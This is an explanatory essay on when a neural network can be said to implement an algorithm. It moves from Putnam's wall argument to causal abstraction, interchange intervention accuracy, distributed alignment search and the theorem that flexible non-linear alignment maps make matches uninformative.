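
The traffic lights are a four-state automaton, so we can use them to show how Putnam's construction works. We watch a wall for eight minutes and label its total physical state in each successive minute, from *s*₁ to *s*₈. Each state is a range of detailed physical states, and the ranges don't overlap, because outside influences such as radiation and gravity keep the wall from being in exactly the same detailed state twice. We then group the eight states as follows.

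| State of the lights | The wall is in this state when it is in |
|---|---|
| Red | *s*₁ or *s*₅ |
| Red and amber | *s*₂ or *s*₆ |
| Green | *s*₃ or *s*₇ |
| Amber | *s*₄ or *s*₈ |

The wall now goes through the whole cycle twice, in the right order. The same trick works for any other automaton without inputs, since only the grouping changes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* calls the underlying view the *simple mapping account*, on which a system performs a computation if some mapping makes its sequence of physical states mirror the sequence of computational states. If such a mapping were enough for a network to run an algorithm, then what interpretability researchers discover about the network would also be true of an ordinary wall.

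One reply is that the computation comes entirely from the mapping. The philosopher Jack Copeland objected that Putnam starts with the computation and then divides up the physical system to fit it. The forum post *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* observes that a list of consecutive whole numbers would "implement" any program equally well if each step were paired with a number. Someone who already knows the steps learns nothing from the list.

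### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, argues that the wall matches only one run of the machine. Real traffic lights would still go from red to red-and-amber if circumstances were different, but a draught might have sent the wall from *s*₁ into some other state. The mapping also leaves out any state that the run does not reach. If we watch the wall for only three minutes, nothing in it corresponds to amber, so the mapping does not specify what would follow amber.

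Chalmers then shows that Putnam could repair the argument. Suppose the wall contains a clock, which reliably passes through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. The clock makes the sequence reliable, and other dial settings supply states for the parts of the automaton that one run misses. Any system with a clock and a dial therefore runs every automaton that takes no inputs. Chalmers accepts this result and concludes that such automata have too little structure to describe a mind.

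A program that takes inputs is harder to map onto a wall. If a traffic light stays green until a pedestrian presses a button, the wall has to respond to the button, whereas a clock would keep running whether or not anyone pressed it. Requiring the right response to inputs still doesn't exclude trivial cases. Chalmers shows that a system with the right outputs, a dial and a record of all its past inputs would run every automaton with the same input-output behaviour. For example, such a system that always outputs zero would count as running a program that works out whether each number is prime and then outputs zero regardless of the answer.

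His solution is to require separate parts. In a *combinatorial-state automaton*, each state is a list of values, one for each component. Two switches, *p* and *q*, can represent the traffic lights, with (0, 0) for red, (0, 1) for red-and-amber, (1, 1) for green and (1, 0) for amber. At each step, *p* takes *q*'s previous value, and *q* takes the opposite of *p*'s previous value.

A physical system runs this automaton only if it has two separate regions that would follow these rules from every combination of values. Putnam's mapping fails this test because it defines both *p* and *q* by the state of the whole wall. *p* is 1 when the wall is in *s*₃, *s*₄, *s*₇ or *s*₈, and *q* is 1 when it is in *s*₂, *s*₃, *s*₆ or *s*₇, so nobody can flip *p* and leave *q* alone. Two patches of plaster would be separate, but neither reliably copies the other. In the toy network, by contrast, a researcher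 can set *b* to 0 without changing *a*.

Chalmers admits that his account is in one way too weak. A system with three parts, each of which records everything that all three have done, would satisfy his conditions for automata that it doesn't seem to run. But the system would triple in size at every step. After 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size, so no such system is ever likely to exist.

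Chalmers's other worry, that the account may be too strict, matters more for neural networks. A computer with virtual memory moves a stored value from place to place, so the value has no region of its own. Similarly, researchers often match a variable to a direction in a network's activation space, and several directions can involve the same neurons. Chalmers leaves open how far to relax the requirement for separate regions. If it were dropped altogether, the wall would again count as implementing a computation, and a theorem about neural networks shows that very flexible mappings bring back a form of triviality.

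The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes other restrictions. Peter Godfrey-Smith would allow a mapping to group physical states together only if they are physically similar. Anderson and Piccinini require each physical state to be exactly as informative about the rest of the computation as the computational state it corresponds to. The wall fails this test because one can tell from *s*₅ that this is the second red, but not from "red" alone. The mapping for the toy network would also fail a strict version of the test applied to single neurons. When *a* is 2, both inputs must be on and the answer must be "no", but the answer can't be determined from "at least one input is on".

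In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defends a weaker form of Putnam's result, that over a limited time every open system goes through the same sequence of states as a program on one particular run. This may be a problem for theories of consciousness, but it is much less of a problem for explanations of networks, because people want to know what a network would do with untried inputs.

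Even on Chalmers's account, one system usually runs several automata at once. Shagrir, in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, thinks such cases undermine the view that running the right computation is enough for having a mind. They also count against the idea that a network has a single correct explanation. Chalmers says that our purposes may determine which description we use, but that whether the description is true of the system is objective.

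### How much detail to include

The easiest way to meet the one-to-one standard is to leave nothing out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that every network has a "straightforward explanation" for each output, which is a record of every step of the computation that produced it. This record is a formal proof that the network gives that output for that input, but it is no more illuminating than the full list of weights.

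Miłkowski (2016), in *Explanatory completeness and idealization in large brain simulations*, connects the problem with Bonini's paradox, which is that a model as complex as its target is just as hard to understand. He thinks models of systems as complex as brains need idealisations.

Critics have accused mechanists of holding that more detail always makes an explanation better, but Craver denies this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, he acknowledges that an ideally complete explanation would often be unwieldy and that scientists have good practical reasons to omit details. The *Notes* ask how we should think about an ideal that perhaps nobody should ever achieve.

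In 2020 Craver and Kaplan gave a fuller answer, arguing that only *relevant* details improve an explanation and that relevance depends on a contrast, since people ask why one thing happened rather than another. For example, when both inputs are 1, the toy network outputs *a* − 2*b* = 2 − 2 = 0.

- Why was the output 0 rather than 2? Because *b* was 1 rather than 0.
- Why was it 0 rather than 1? Because the weight on *b* is −2 rather than −1.

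This answers the objection that the mapping requirement demands a copy of the mechanism. But if each contrast picks out its own set of relevant parts, a network has as many mechanisms as there are contrasts. Someone then has to explain how these mechanisms fit together, which brings the mechanists closer to the integrative standard than their emphasis on mapping suggests.

### Do deep networks explain vision?

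Neuroscientists have been arguing about mapping in the reverse case, where they use an artificial network as a model to try to explain the ventral visual system, the part of the brain that recognises objects. Networks trained on images predict the responses of visual neurons to new pictures much better than traditional models do. Many researchers also match the networks' successive layers to successive areas of the brain.

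In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement over these deep neural networks (DNNs) to different ideas of explanation. Researchers who require an accurate description of the brain's causal structure point out that the networks don't match the brain in detail. Others accept a network that is accurate only at a more abstract level, as long as it improves our understanding.

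Colaço and colleagues recommend asking which features of the network a researcher attributes to the brain. Nobody claims that a layer has as many units as the corresponding brain area has neurons, so a mismatch in those numbers is no objection to the analogy. A researcher might also attribute the network's hierarchy of stages to the brain without attributing its learning rule. Craver, who helped introduce the mapping requirement, is a coauthor and so endorses a selective version of it here.

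Researchers can test such attributions. In a 2022 study that Colaço and colleagues discuss, Sexton and Love mapped brain activity onto the activations of a network and examined how this affected its ability to categorise. If layers correspond to brain areas in order, activity from early areas should work best in early layers. But even activity from earlier areas reproduced the network's performance only when they mapped it to a high layer. This is evidence against a one-to-one match between layers and areas, though it doesn't show that networks are useless for explaining, say, how people learn to recognise objects.

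The mapping itself can also be hard to understand. Researchers commonly use linear regression to predict each neuron's firing rate from a weighted sum of the network's activations. A good prediction shows that the activations contain the relevant information, but because the sum combines many units, the neuron has no single counterpart in the network. It is unclear what such a match implies about how the brain works.

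## Causal abstraction: a mapping that must survive intervention

A regression can find information in a network's activations that the network never uses. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to recovering a word from the ripples made by throwing its block letters into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might be able to do it, but that is no evidence that the pond represents the word. An intervention can test whether a network uses a piece of information.

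Causal abstraction requires the mapping between a network and an explanatory algorithm to hold when someone changes values inside the network. Many neurons may correspond to one step of the algorithm, and some to none. Geiger and colleagues offer causal abstraction as a more exact version of Chalmers's requirement that a system share the causal structure of the computation it runs.

### Two routes to the same result

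A *causal model* consists of variables, the values each can take, and a rule for each variable that sets its value from the values of others. Neural networks and algorithms are both causal models. In a neural network, the variables are the neurons.

The psychologist David Premack introduced a task that suits both. Given two pairs of objects, the task is to decide whether the pairs are alike in being matched or mismatched. Two circles and two squares get a "yes", and so do a circle with a square and a star with a cross. Two circles and a star with a cross get a "no". (Humans and chimpanzees can learn the task, but other primates have not shown that they can.) If the objects are *x*₁ to *x*₄, the obvious algorithm has three steps:

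*B*₁ = "same" if *x*₁ = *x*₂, otherwise "different"

*B*₂ = "same" if *x*₃ = *x*₄, otherwise "different"

*C* = "yes" if *B*₁ = *B*₂, otherwise "no"

Let L be a network and H an algorithm that might explain it. H is an *exact transformation* of L if

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention *i* in an agreed set. The symbols mean the following.

- L_i is the network with intervention *i* in place.
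- Run gives the values of all the variables once the computation has finished.
- τ (tau) translates the network's values into the algorithm's values.
- ω (omega) translates an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm.

The left side of the equation is the result of intervening on the network, running it and then translating the outcome. The right side is the result of translating the intervention first and then running the algorithm. The two sides must have the same values. Choosing an input also counts as an intervention, so the equation covers the network's ordinary behaviour as well as experiments on its internals.

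The interventions in the agreed set have to be modular. The order of changes to two different variables must not matter, and a second change to a single variable must override the first.

### From groups of neurons to single variables

In a *constructive abstraction*, each variable of the algorithm has its own group of neurons, and a rule converts that group's activations into the variable's value. The groups do not overlap, and some neurons may belong to none. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) show that any such mapping combines three operations: leaving out neurons, merging a group of neurons into one variable, and merging several values into one.

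Merging values can improve an explanation. In an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, a bird has learned to peck at anything red. It is misleading to say that the bird pecked because the target was crimson, since it would also have pecked at a scarlet one.

But merging values can erase a distinction that a later variable depends on. Suppose *X* is 0 or 1 and *Y* is always *X* + 2. If the mapping translates both values of *X* as "true", the algorithm can no longer determine whether *Y* should be 2 or 3, so the equation for *Y* fails.

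In a constructive abstraction, many neurons can map to one variable, but each variable has its own group of neurons. Someone who holds the one-to-one standard could therefore accept a constructive abstraction if a group of neurons counts as a part.

### A network that compares two pairs

Geiger and colleagues give an example of a network, with weights chosen by hand, that fits the algorithm for Premack's task. Its inputs are 0 or 1. The first layer has four neurons:

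*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁)

*h*₃ = max(0, *x*₃ − *x*₄)

*h*₄ = max(0, *x*₄ − *x*₃)

The second layer also has four:

*k*₁ = max(0, *h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄)

*k*₂ = max(0, *h*₃ + *h*₄ − *h*₁ − *h*₂)

*k*₃ = *h*₁ + *h*₂

*k*₄ = *h*₃ + *h*₄

The output is

*y* = max(0, *k*₁ + *k*₂ − 0.99*k*₃ − 0.99*k*₄)

where 0 means "yes" and any positive number means "no".

| Inputs | *h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃, *h*₄ | *k*₁, *k*₂, *k*₃, *k*₄ | *y* | Answer |
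|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | no |
| 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | no |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | yes |

The other twelve inputs add no new cases. The pair 1, 1 has the same effect as 0, 0. Reversing 1, 0 to 0, 1 only moves the activation to the neighbouring neuron, and the second layer uses only the sum of the two neurons.

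Text versions of the paper that have +0.99 instead of −0.99 contain a sign error, because the output in the last row would then be 1.98, a wrong "no". In the programming notebook *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)*, Geiger builds a larger version of the network and sets the corresponding weights to −0.999999.

In the mapping, *B*₁ corresponds to *h*₁ and *h*₂ together, and its value is "same" when *h*₁ and *h*₂ are equal. *B*₂ corresponds to *h*₃ and *h*₄ in the same way, and *C* corresponds to *y*. Nothing in the algorithm corresponds to the second layer.

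To test the mapping, we run the network on the inputs 0, 0, 1, 0, for which the answer is "no". We then replace *h*₁ and *h*₂ with their values from a run on 0, 1, 1, 1, which are 0 and 1. The first layer is now 0, 1, 1, 0, the second is 0, 0, 1, 1, and the output is 0, which means "yes". In the algorithm, the same swap changes *B*₁ from "same" to "different". *B*₂ was already "different", so the algorithm's answer also changes to "yes".

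There are 16 × 16 = 256 such swaps for *B*₁, another 256 for *B*₂, and 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 that replace both, each from its own source. All 4,608 agree with the algorithm, because *h*₁ + *h*₂ and *h*₃ + *h*₄ are each still 0 or 1 after any swap, and the table covers all four combinations.

Arbitrary changes can break the match. If we force *h*₁ and *h*₂ both to 1 on the inputs 0, 0, 0, 0, they are equal, so *B*₁ should be "same" and the answer "yes". But *k*₁ and *k*₃ are now 2, and the output is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, which means "no". No input produces this state, since at most one of *h*₁ and *h*₂ can be positive. Constructive abstraction therefore considers only values that the network reaches on some input.

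This restriction is reasonable, but with it, passing the test supports conclusions only about a certain range of inputs. Suppose the inputs could be any numbers, and the objects in one pair differed by 1 and those in the other by 0.001. Both pairs are mismatched, so the right answer is "yes", but the output would be 0.999 − 0.99 × 1.001, or about 0.008, which means "no".

### Scoring a mapping by swaps

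Replacing an internal value with the one it would have on a different input is an *interchange intervention*. The input whose run researchers alter is the *base*, and the input that supplies the new value is the *source*. To score a mapping, they

1. choose a base, a source and a variable of the algorithm;
2. run the algorithm on the source, copy the variable's value into a run on the base, and record the answer;
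3. do the same in the network with the activations that correspond to the variable;
4. check whether the two answers agree; and
5. repeat this for many choices of base and source.

The share of cases that agree is the *interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA. Geiger tried 2,048 swaps on the larger hand-built network and found an IIA of 100 per cent. If the base and source were always the same input, no swap would change anything, and IIA would measure how often the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

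In 2022, Chan and colleagues introduced a related test called *causal scrubbing*. Researchers take everything that should not matter under their hypothesis and replace it with values from other inputs, rather than changing a value that should matter. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before.

In the equality network, the hypothesis is that only the equality of *h*₁ and *h*₂ matters, not which of them is positive. We can therefore replace the two values with those from any other input with the same *B*₁, and the network still gives the right answer every time. If we falsely hypothesized that the network ignores the second pair, we could take *h*₃ and *h*₄ from a random input, but the network would then be right only half the time.

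### Variables that share neurons

People who build a network by hand can give each variable its own neurons, but training rarely produces such a tidy arrangement. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a network that checks whether two inputs are both on:

*h*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂

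*h*₂ = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂

*y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 1.8

A positive output means "yes". The network outputs −1.8 for (0, 0), −0.52 for (1, 0), −1.2 for (0, 1) and 0.08 for (1, 1), so it is right on all four inputs.

An algorithm for this task could store each input in its own variable and then check whether both are on. Suppose we match the first variable to *h*₁ and the second to *h*₂. With the base 0, 1 and the source 1, 1, replacing the first variable's value with the one from the source should change the answer to "yes". In the network, *h*₁ becomes 0.60 and *h*₂ stays at 0.94. The output is then −0.26, or "no", so the mapping fails even though the network solves the task.

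The reason is that the weights rotate the point (*x*₁, *x*₂) by 20 degrees, so each neuron holds a mixture of the two inputs. Rotating the point back separates them:

*r*₁ = 0.94*h*₁ + 0.34*h*₂ = *x*₁

*r*₂ = −0.34*h*₁ + 0.94*h*₂ = *x*₂

(The weights are rounded.) If we swap *r*₁ instead of *h*₁ and convert the result back into activations, the neurons become 0.60 and 1.28. The output is then 0.08, which is the correct "yes".

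A *translation* of this kind uses an invertible function, the *alignment map*, to describe the same network with different variables without losing information. Geiger and colleagues hold that a system implements a computation only if the computation is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the system. This view is harder to reconcile with the one-to-one standard, because *r*₁ and *r*₂ each depend on both neurons. A defender of that standard would have to count directions in activation space as parts.

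Some translations are much stranger than a rotation. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit for Premack's task that stores two results: whether the first pair matches, and the final answer, which it computes directly from all four inputs. It has no variable for the second pair. But the second pair matches if and only if the two stored results agree, so a translation can recover *B*₂ and with it the whole three-step algorithm.

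But the interventions are awkward. To set *B*₁ to "different", an experimenter has to fix the first stored result and also rewrite the rule for the second so that it gives "yes" when *x*₃ and *x*₄ differ. Many people would deny that this circuit works by comparing each pair and then comparing the results. Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept that it implements the algorithm, but doubt that every implementation gives a good explanation.

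### Searching for the right rotation

For a trained network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) finds one by trial and error. Researchers first write down an algorithm, then choose a layer of the network and how many dimensions of its activation space each variable gets. The search starts with an arbitrary rotation and repeats four steps:

1. Run the network on a base and a source, and rotate the layer's activations in both runs.
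2. Replace the base's values in the chosen dimensions with the source's values.
3. Rotate back and let the rest of the network run.
4. Compare the output with the algorithm's answer after the same swap, and adjust the rotation slightly to reduce the error.

The network's weights stay fixed throughout, so the search changes only the mapping.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a three-layer network on Premack's task, with each object represented by a list of random numbers. They tried three algorithms that always give the right answer. The table shows the best IIA that DAS found for each.

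| What the algorithm stores | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Whether the first pair matches | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Which object comes first | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

The last algorithm's IIA was little better than chance, although its answers are as good as those of the other two. This is the best evidence here that IIA measures more than output. The first two algorithms are compatible, since the second is the first with one variable left out.

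Mappings that gave each variable its own neurons did much worse. For the algorithm that stores both comparisons, a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached only 0.60, and the neuron-by-neuron mapping closest to the learned rotation reached 0.73. The DAS figures are somewhat inflated, because each is the best of three runs and was measured on the same examples used to learn the rotation.

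DAS also worked on BERT, a 12-layer language model, after it was further trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word. Being in a taxi implies being in a car, but negation reverses the direction of the implication, so not playing sitars doesn't imply not playing any instrument. The algorithm stores whether one word implies the other and whether the sentences contain a negation. With 256 dimensions for each variable, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 in the ninth layer, compared with 0.51 for the closest neuron-by-neuron mapping.

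Geiger, Wu and colleagues then examined the dimensions that seemed to store the relation between the words. A second rotation split them into a part for each word, with an IIA of 0.98. BERT had apparently stored the two words rather than the relation between them, so its perfect score was compatible with two accounts of what the dimensions represent. When they tried to split the equality network's first comparison in the same way, IIA was about 0.51, so that network did seem to store the comparison itself.

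*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended the method to Alpaca, a language model with about seven billion weights. The task was to determine whether a price lies between two bounds, and the study found a good match with an algorithm that checks each bound separately. In an example from Bau Lab's *Distributed Alignment Search*, the bounds are 5 and 8 and the number is 9.3, so it passes the lower-bound check and fails the upper-bound check. Copying the lower-bound result into a run where the number lies within its bounds should leave the answer at "yes", while copying the upper-bound result should change it to "no".

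For a layer with *n* dimensions and an algorithm with *m* variables, the computation ordinary DAS requires grows with *n* × *m*. The Alpaca study used Boundless DAS, a version that learns how many dimensions each variable needs, so the computation grows only with *m*. Researchers still had to choose which words' activations to examine. A later system, *HyperDAS*, automates this choice with a second network.

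A powerful search may find a mapping even in a network that hasn't learned the task. To check this, Geiger, Wu and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights, which performed at chance on Premack's task. The search couldn't raise IIA in small networks, but it could when the inner layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, because it had more random structure to exploit. The result for the trained network is more convincing because its inner layers had only 16 or 32 neurons.

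### How accurate a match needs to be

Perfect matches are unlikely in networks trained on complicated tasks, so researchers usually settle for an *approximate abstraction*. To define one, they choose how to score the agreement between two results, how often each intervention should occur, and how to combine the scores into a single number. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues call the algorithm an η-approximate abstraction if this number exceeds a cutoff η (eta). IIA is the special case where the score is 1 if the answers agree and 0 if they don't, and the final number is the average score.

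Average error and largest error can give different pictures of how well an algorithm works. Suppose a simple algorithm for adding whole numbers first rounds each one down to a multiple of ten. For 17 + 15 it gives 10 + 10 = 20, whereas the true sum, 32, rounds down to 30. The algorithm is wrong by 10 whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of digits. Its average error over all 100 pairs is therefore 4.5, but its largest error is 10. The average may be enough for someone who wants a rough idea of typical sums, but a guarantee depends on the largest error.

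The theory doesn't fix a value for η. An IIA of 90 per cent has to be compared with what a bad mapping would score. In Premack's task with evenly mixed inputs, half of the swaps of a single variable should leave the answer unchanged, because the base and source have the same value for that variable. A mapping to neurons that don't affect the answer would pass all of these and score 50 per cent. If a mapping with 90 per cent IIA also passes all of them, it is right on only 80 per cent of the swaps that should change the answer. Researchers would do better to report the two kinds of swap separately.

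An average is also a poor way to rule out rare behaviour. Suppose a network follows an algorithm except when the input contains a certain phrase, which appears in one input out of 10,000. About two in 10,000 random swaps would involve such an input, so IIA could be as high as 99.98 per cent. That score may be enough to support a summary of how the network normally works, but not a claim that it contains no hidden mechanism.

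The algorithm that matches a network most accurately isn't always the best explanation of it. Geiger and colleagues consider a network that treats one mismatched pair as if it matched. An algorithm with an exception for that pair would fit the network perfectly. But with the simpler algorithm, which has no exception, we can say that the network *misrepresents* the pair, which explains the wrong answer. The simpler algorithm may also be a better guide to new cases. This favours the integrative standard, under which a small discrepancy between algorithm and network is something to explain rather than a reason to reject the account.

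### When the rest of the network compensates

The intervention test faces a different difficulty, because later components can compensate for a change. McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this *self-repair* between whole attention layers. They saw it even in language models trained without dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training and so favours backups.

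A made-up network with one input, 0 or 1, shows what this does to the test:

*m* = *x*

*r* = max(0, *x* − *m*)

*y* = *m* + *r*

Normally *m* copies the input to the output, and *r* is 0. If we force *m* to 0 when the input is 1, *r* becomes 1 and the output is still 1. Someone who judged *m* only by removing it would conclude that it does nothing, although it produces the output in every ordinary run.

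An algorithm can also disagree with the network under interchange interventions. Suppose the algorithm stores its input in a variable and then outputs it, and the variable is matched to *m*. The algorithm and the network agree on three of the four combinations of base and source, but when the base is 1 and the source is 0, the algorithm outputs 0 and the network outputs 1. IIA is therefore 75 per cent, even though the algorithm correctly describes the network's behaviour without interventions.

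One way to restore the match is to assign *m* and *r* to the same variable and swap them together. The source then supplies 0 for both, the output is 0, and IIA rises to 100 per cent. But the mapping no longer separates *m* from its backup, so it would mislead someone who wanted to remove the behaviour by deleting *m*.

The alternative is to include the backup in the algorithm as a second variable, which is on when the input is on but the first variable is off. The answer is "yes" if either variable is on. This algorithm correctly predicts that the output doesn't change when we disable *m*. But ordinary swaps can't fully test the backup, because *r* is 0 on every input in an unaltered run. Researchers need a *recursive* interchange intervention, which takes its value from a run they have already altered. Here they would set *m* to 0 on the input 1, record that *r* is 1, and insert that value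 into a run on the input 0. The output becomes 1, as the extended algorithm predicts.

Self-repair therefore doesn't refute causal abstraction, because the backup is a real part of the network's causal structure and a complete account should include it. But it makes a failed test harder to interpret. The proposed algorithm may be wrong, or it may describe the normal process correctly and omit what happens after damage. The downstream predictions that Hu and colleagues recommend can help distinguish these cases. Researchers also have to say which interventions their explanation is meant to cover, since a backup that can be left out of an account of ordinary behaviour must be included in one meant for editing the network.

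## Why a perfect mapping can be uninformative

A bad explanation can pass an intervention test. Before researchers match a network's activations to an algorithm's variables, they re-describe the activations with an alignment map, and causal abstraction requires only that this map be invertible. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if any invertible map is allowed, then under five assumptions every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. A perfect match then shows only that the network solves the task, which researchers could check from its outputs alone.

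### How a map can do the algorithm's work

Suppose a network has four possible inputs, numbered 1 to 4, and each produces a different pattern of activations in a certain layer. We want to match this layer to an algorithm with one inner variable, which the network may not use. We choose an alignment map that re-describes the layer with two coordinates, both equal to the input's number, so input 1 has the coordinates (1, 1) and input 2 has (2, 2). The first coordinate stands for the algorithm's variable. Because this coordinate identifies the input, it also determines the value the variable should have.

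An interchange intervention with base 3 and source 1 replaces the first coordinate and gives (1, 3). No input produces this pair in an ordinary run, so we are free to decide which activations it stands for. If the algorithm outputs "yes" after the same swap, we assign (1, 3) to some unused activations that make the network output "yes". We can do the same for all twelve mixed pairs. The network's output then matches the algorithm's on every swap, but only because we built the algorithm's outputs into the map.

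The proof extends this trick to algorithms with several variables by working through the network one layer at a time, using a spare coordinate in each layer to record what happened earlier. It also covers infinitely many inputs, because activations in the proof are real numbers, and even an endless list of points can't include every point in a continuous region. So there are always unused activations that lead to the right output.

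Such a map is essentially a lookup table. With 1,000 inputs, it needs 999,000 entries for the mixed pairs. By contrast, a single angle described the rotation that separated the two inputs in the network with 20-degree weights. Sutter and colleagues call their construction a form of extreme overfitting. Their construction proves that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited examples.

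### The five assumptions

The theorem assumes that

1. someone could list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ended;
2. no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer;
3. every layer has, for each possible output, some activations that make the network give that output, without a tie;
4. the network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with a neuron to spare in each layer; and
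5. the network gives the right answer to every input.

The first assumption holds for text and digital images. It fails for a network whose inputs can be any real numbers, although a computer can represent only finitely many of them.

The second condition is the most interesting because small networks often violate it. In the toy network that checks whether exactly one input is on, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. A different algorithm could store the first input and then compare it with the second. If the base input is (0, 0), copying the stored variable from (1, 0) should change the answer to "yes", while copying it from (0, 1) should leave the answer at "no". Both sources give the same activations, so no alignment map can get both cases right. More generally, if a network discards information, no alignment map can match it to an algorithm that needs that information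 later.

Large language models seem to discard very little in this sense. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, a transformer (the usual design for language models) with random weights almost surely keeps all its inputs distinct. They also tested a small trained network ten times on 1,280,000 random inputs and never found two with the same activations.

The third assumption can fail in theory because a language model has so many possible next words that some might never be ranked most likely, but earlier research found that this is rare. The fourth is a real constraint on shallow networks, because an algorithm with ten inner steps, each depending on the one before, doesn't fit into a network with three inner layers, whatever map we use.

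The fifth assumption limits which networks "any network" covers. An algorithm that solves a task can't be an abstraction of a network that fails it, because their outputs differ even without interventions. In the experiments, however, networks that fail a task still scored well.

### Matching algorithms to untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues returned to Premack's task of comparing two pairs. They trained a network with three layers of 16 neurons and compared three kinds of alignment map. The identity map leaves the neurons as they are, and the linear map is essentially the rotation that distributed alignment search uses. The non-linear map is itself an invertible network, and its ten layers make it deeper than the network it helps to explain.

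With linear maps, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) again fell sharply by the third layer for the two algorithms that store comparisons. With the non-linear map, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. The decline therefore depends on the assumption that the map is linear, and researchers who took it as evidence of where the network stores its comparisons would be relying on that assumption.

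The most complex map also reached an IIA of over 80 per cent on networks with random weights. These networks can't do the task, so most of the agreement must come from the map.

The algorithm that stores the first object stayed at about 50 per cent even with the non-linear map, although the theorem suggests that a perfect map should exist. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on 1,000 examples, it reached over 99 per cent on those examples. With 1,280,000 examples, it didn't get above 55 per cent even on the training data, presumably because there were too many to memorise. The trained network makes memorising harder because it places inputs with the same answer close together. In the third layer, the closest pair with different answers was about 270 times as far apart as the closest pair with the same answer.

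A second set of experiments used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. In a typical prompt, Juana and Kristi find a mango at a bar, Kristi gives it to someone, and the network has to supply the name "Juana". The algorithm has a single inner variable, which records which name is repeated, and it outputs the other name.

Only the networks with 160 million and 410 million weights learned this task. Yet before any training, networks of all four sizes could be matched to the algorithm with an IIA of 100 per cent. After training, the IIA of the two smaller networks was high but no longer perfect. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the activations of small networks become too similar late in training, so the map can't distinguish the inputs as well.

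A network can match an algorithm for a task it can't do. I think this is because IIA is measured after swapping activations between inputs. When the two inputs differ, a flexible map can put the activations where they produce the right name, even if the network would never have produced it on its own. Researchers should therefore report the network's ordinary accuracy next to its IIA.

The results for untrained networks also depended on which names the test used. In the main experiments, the test sentences were new but reused names from the sentences used to fit the map. When Sutter and colleagues tested the largest network on names not used to fit the map, they found no successful map for the untrained version. The trained version still reached 100 per cent with a non-linear map and did reasonably well with a linear one.

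### Several algorithms for one network

If many algorithms fit one network, we can't tell from a good fit which one the network uses. Statisticians call an explanation *non-identifiable* when the evidence doesn't distinguish it from the alternatives. According to Sutter and colleagues, Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that several algorithms can match the same network, and that one algorithm can match different parts of it.

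A network with two inner neurons can show how this happens. Let *p* be 1 if the first pair in Premack's task matches and 0 otherwise, and let *q* be the same for the second pair. The network answers "yes" when *p* and *q* are equal. Let *s* be 1 in that case and 0 otherwise.

| *p* | *q* | *s* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |

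As in the circuit that stored only the first comparison and the final answer, *p* and *s* together determine *q*, so an invertible map can describe the layer by either pair. This gives us two algorithms:

- The comparing algorithm stores *p* and *q* and checks whether they are equal.
- The copying algorithm stores *p* and *s* and gives *s* as its answer. It never uses *p*.

Suppose we take the first row as the base and the third as the source, and swap *p*. Under the first description, *q* stays at 0, so the network is in the state of the third row and answers "no", as the comparing algorithm predicts. Under the second description, *s* stays at 1, so *q* must also change to 1. The network is then in the state of the last row and answers "yes", as the copying algorithm predicts. Both algorithms have an IIA of 100 per cent, but a different verdict on the first pair would change the answer only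 under the comparing algorithm.

A defender of the one-to-one standard can't choose between the two maps by counting matches, because both maps give each variable its own counterpart. The defender needs another reason to prefer the neurons *p* and *q* to the quantities *p* and *s*.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Allowing only linear maps would settle this case. The network's four states are the corners of a square, with the two "yes" states at opposite corners and the two "no" states at the other two. Both pairs therefore have the same midpoint, and they would still share one after any linear map, because linear maps send midpoints to midpoints. But in the coordinates *p* and *s*, the "yes" states form one side of a square and the "no" states form the opposite side, so their midpoints differ. No linear map can therefore turn the first description into the second. With this restriction,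 the way the network arranges its information matters, so if someone had built the network with neurons for *p* and *s* instead, the restriction would favour the copying algorithm.

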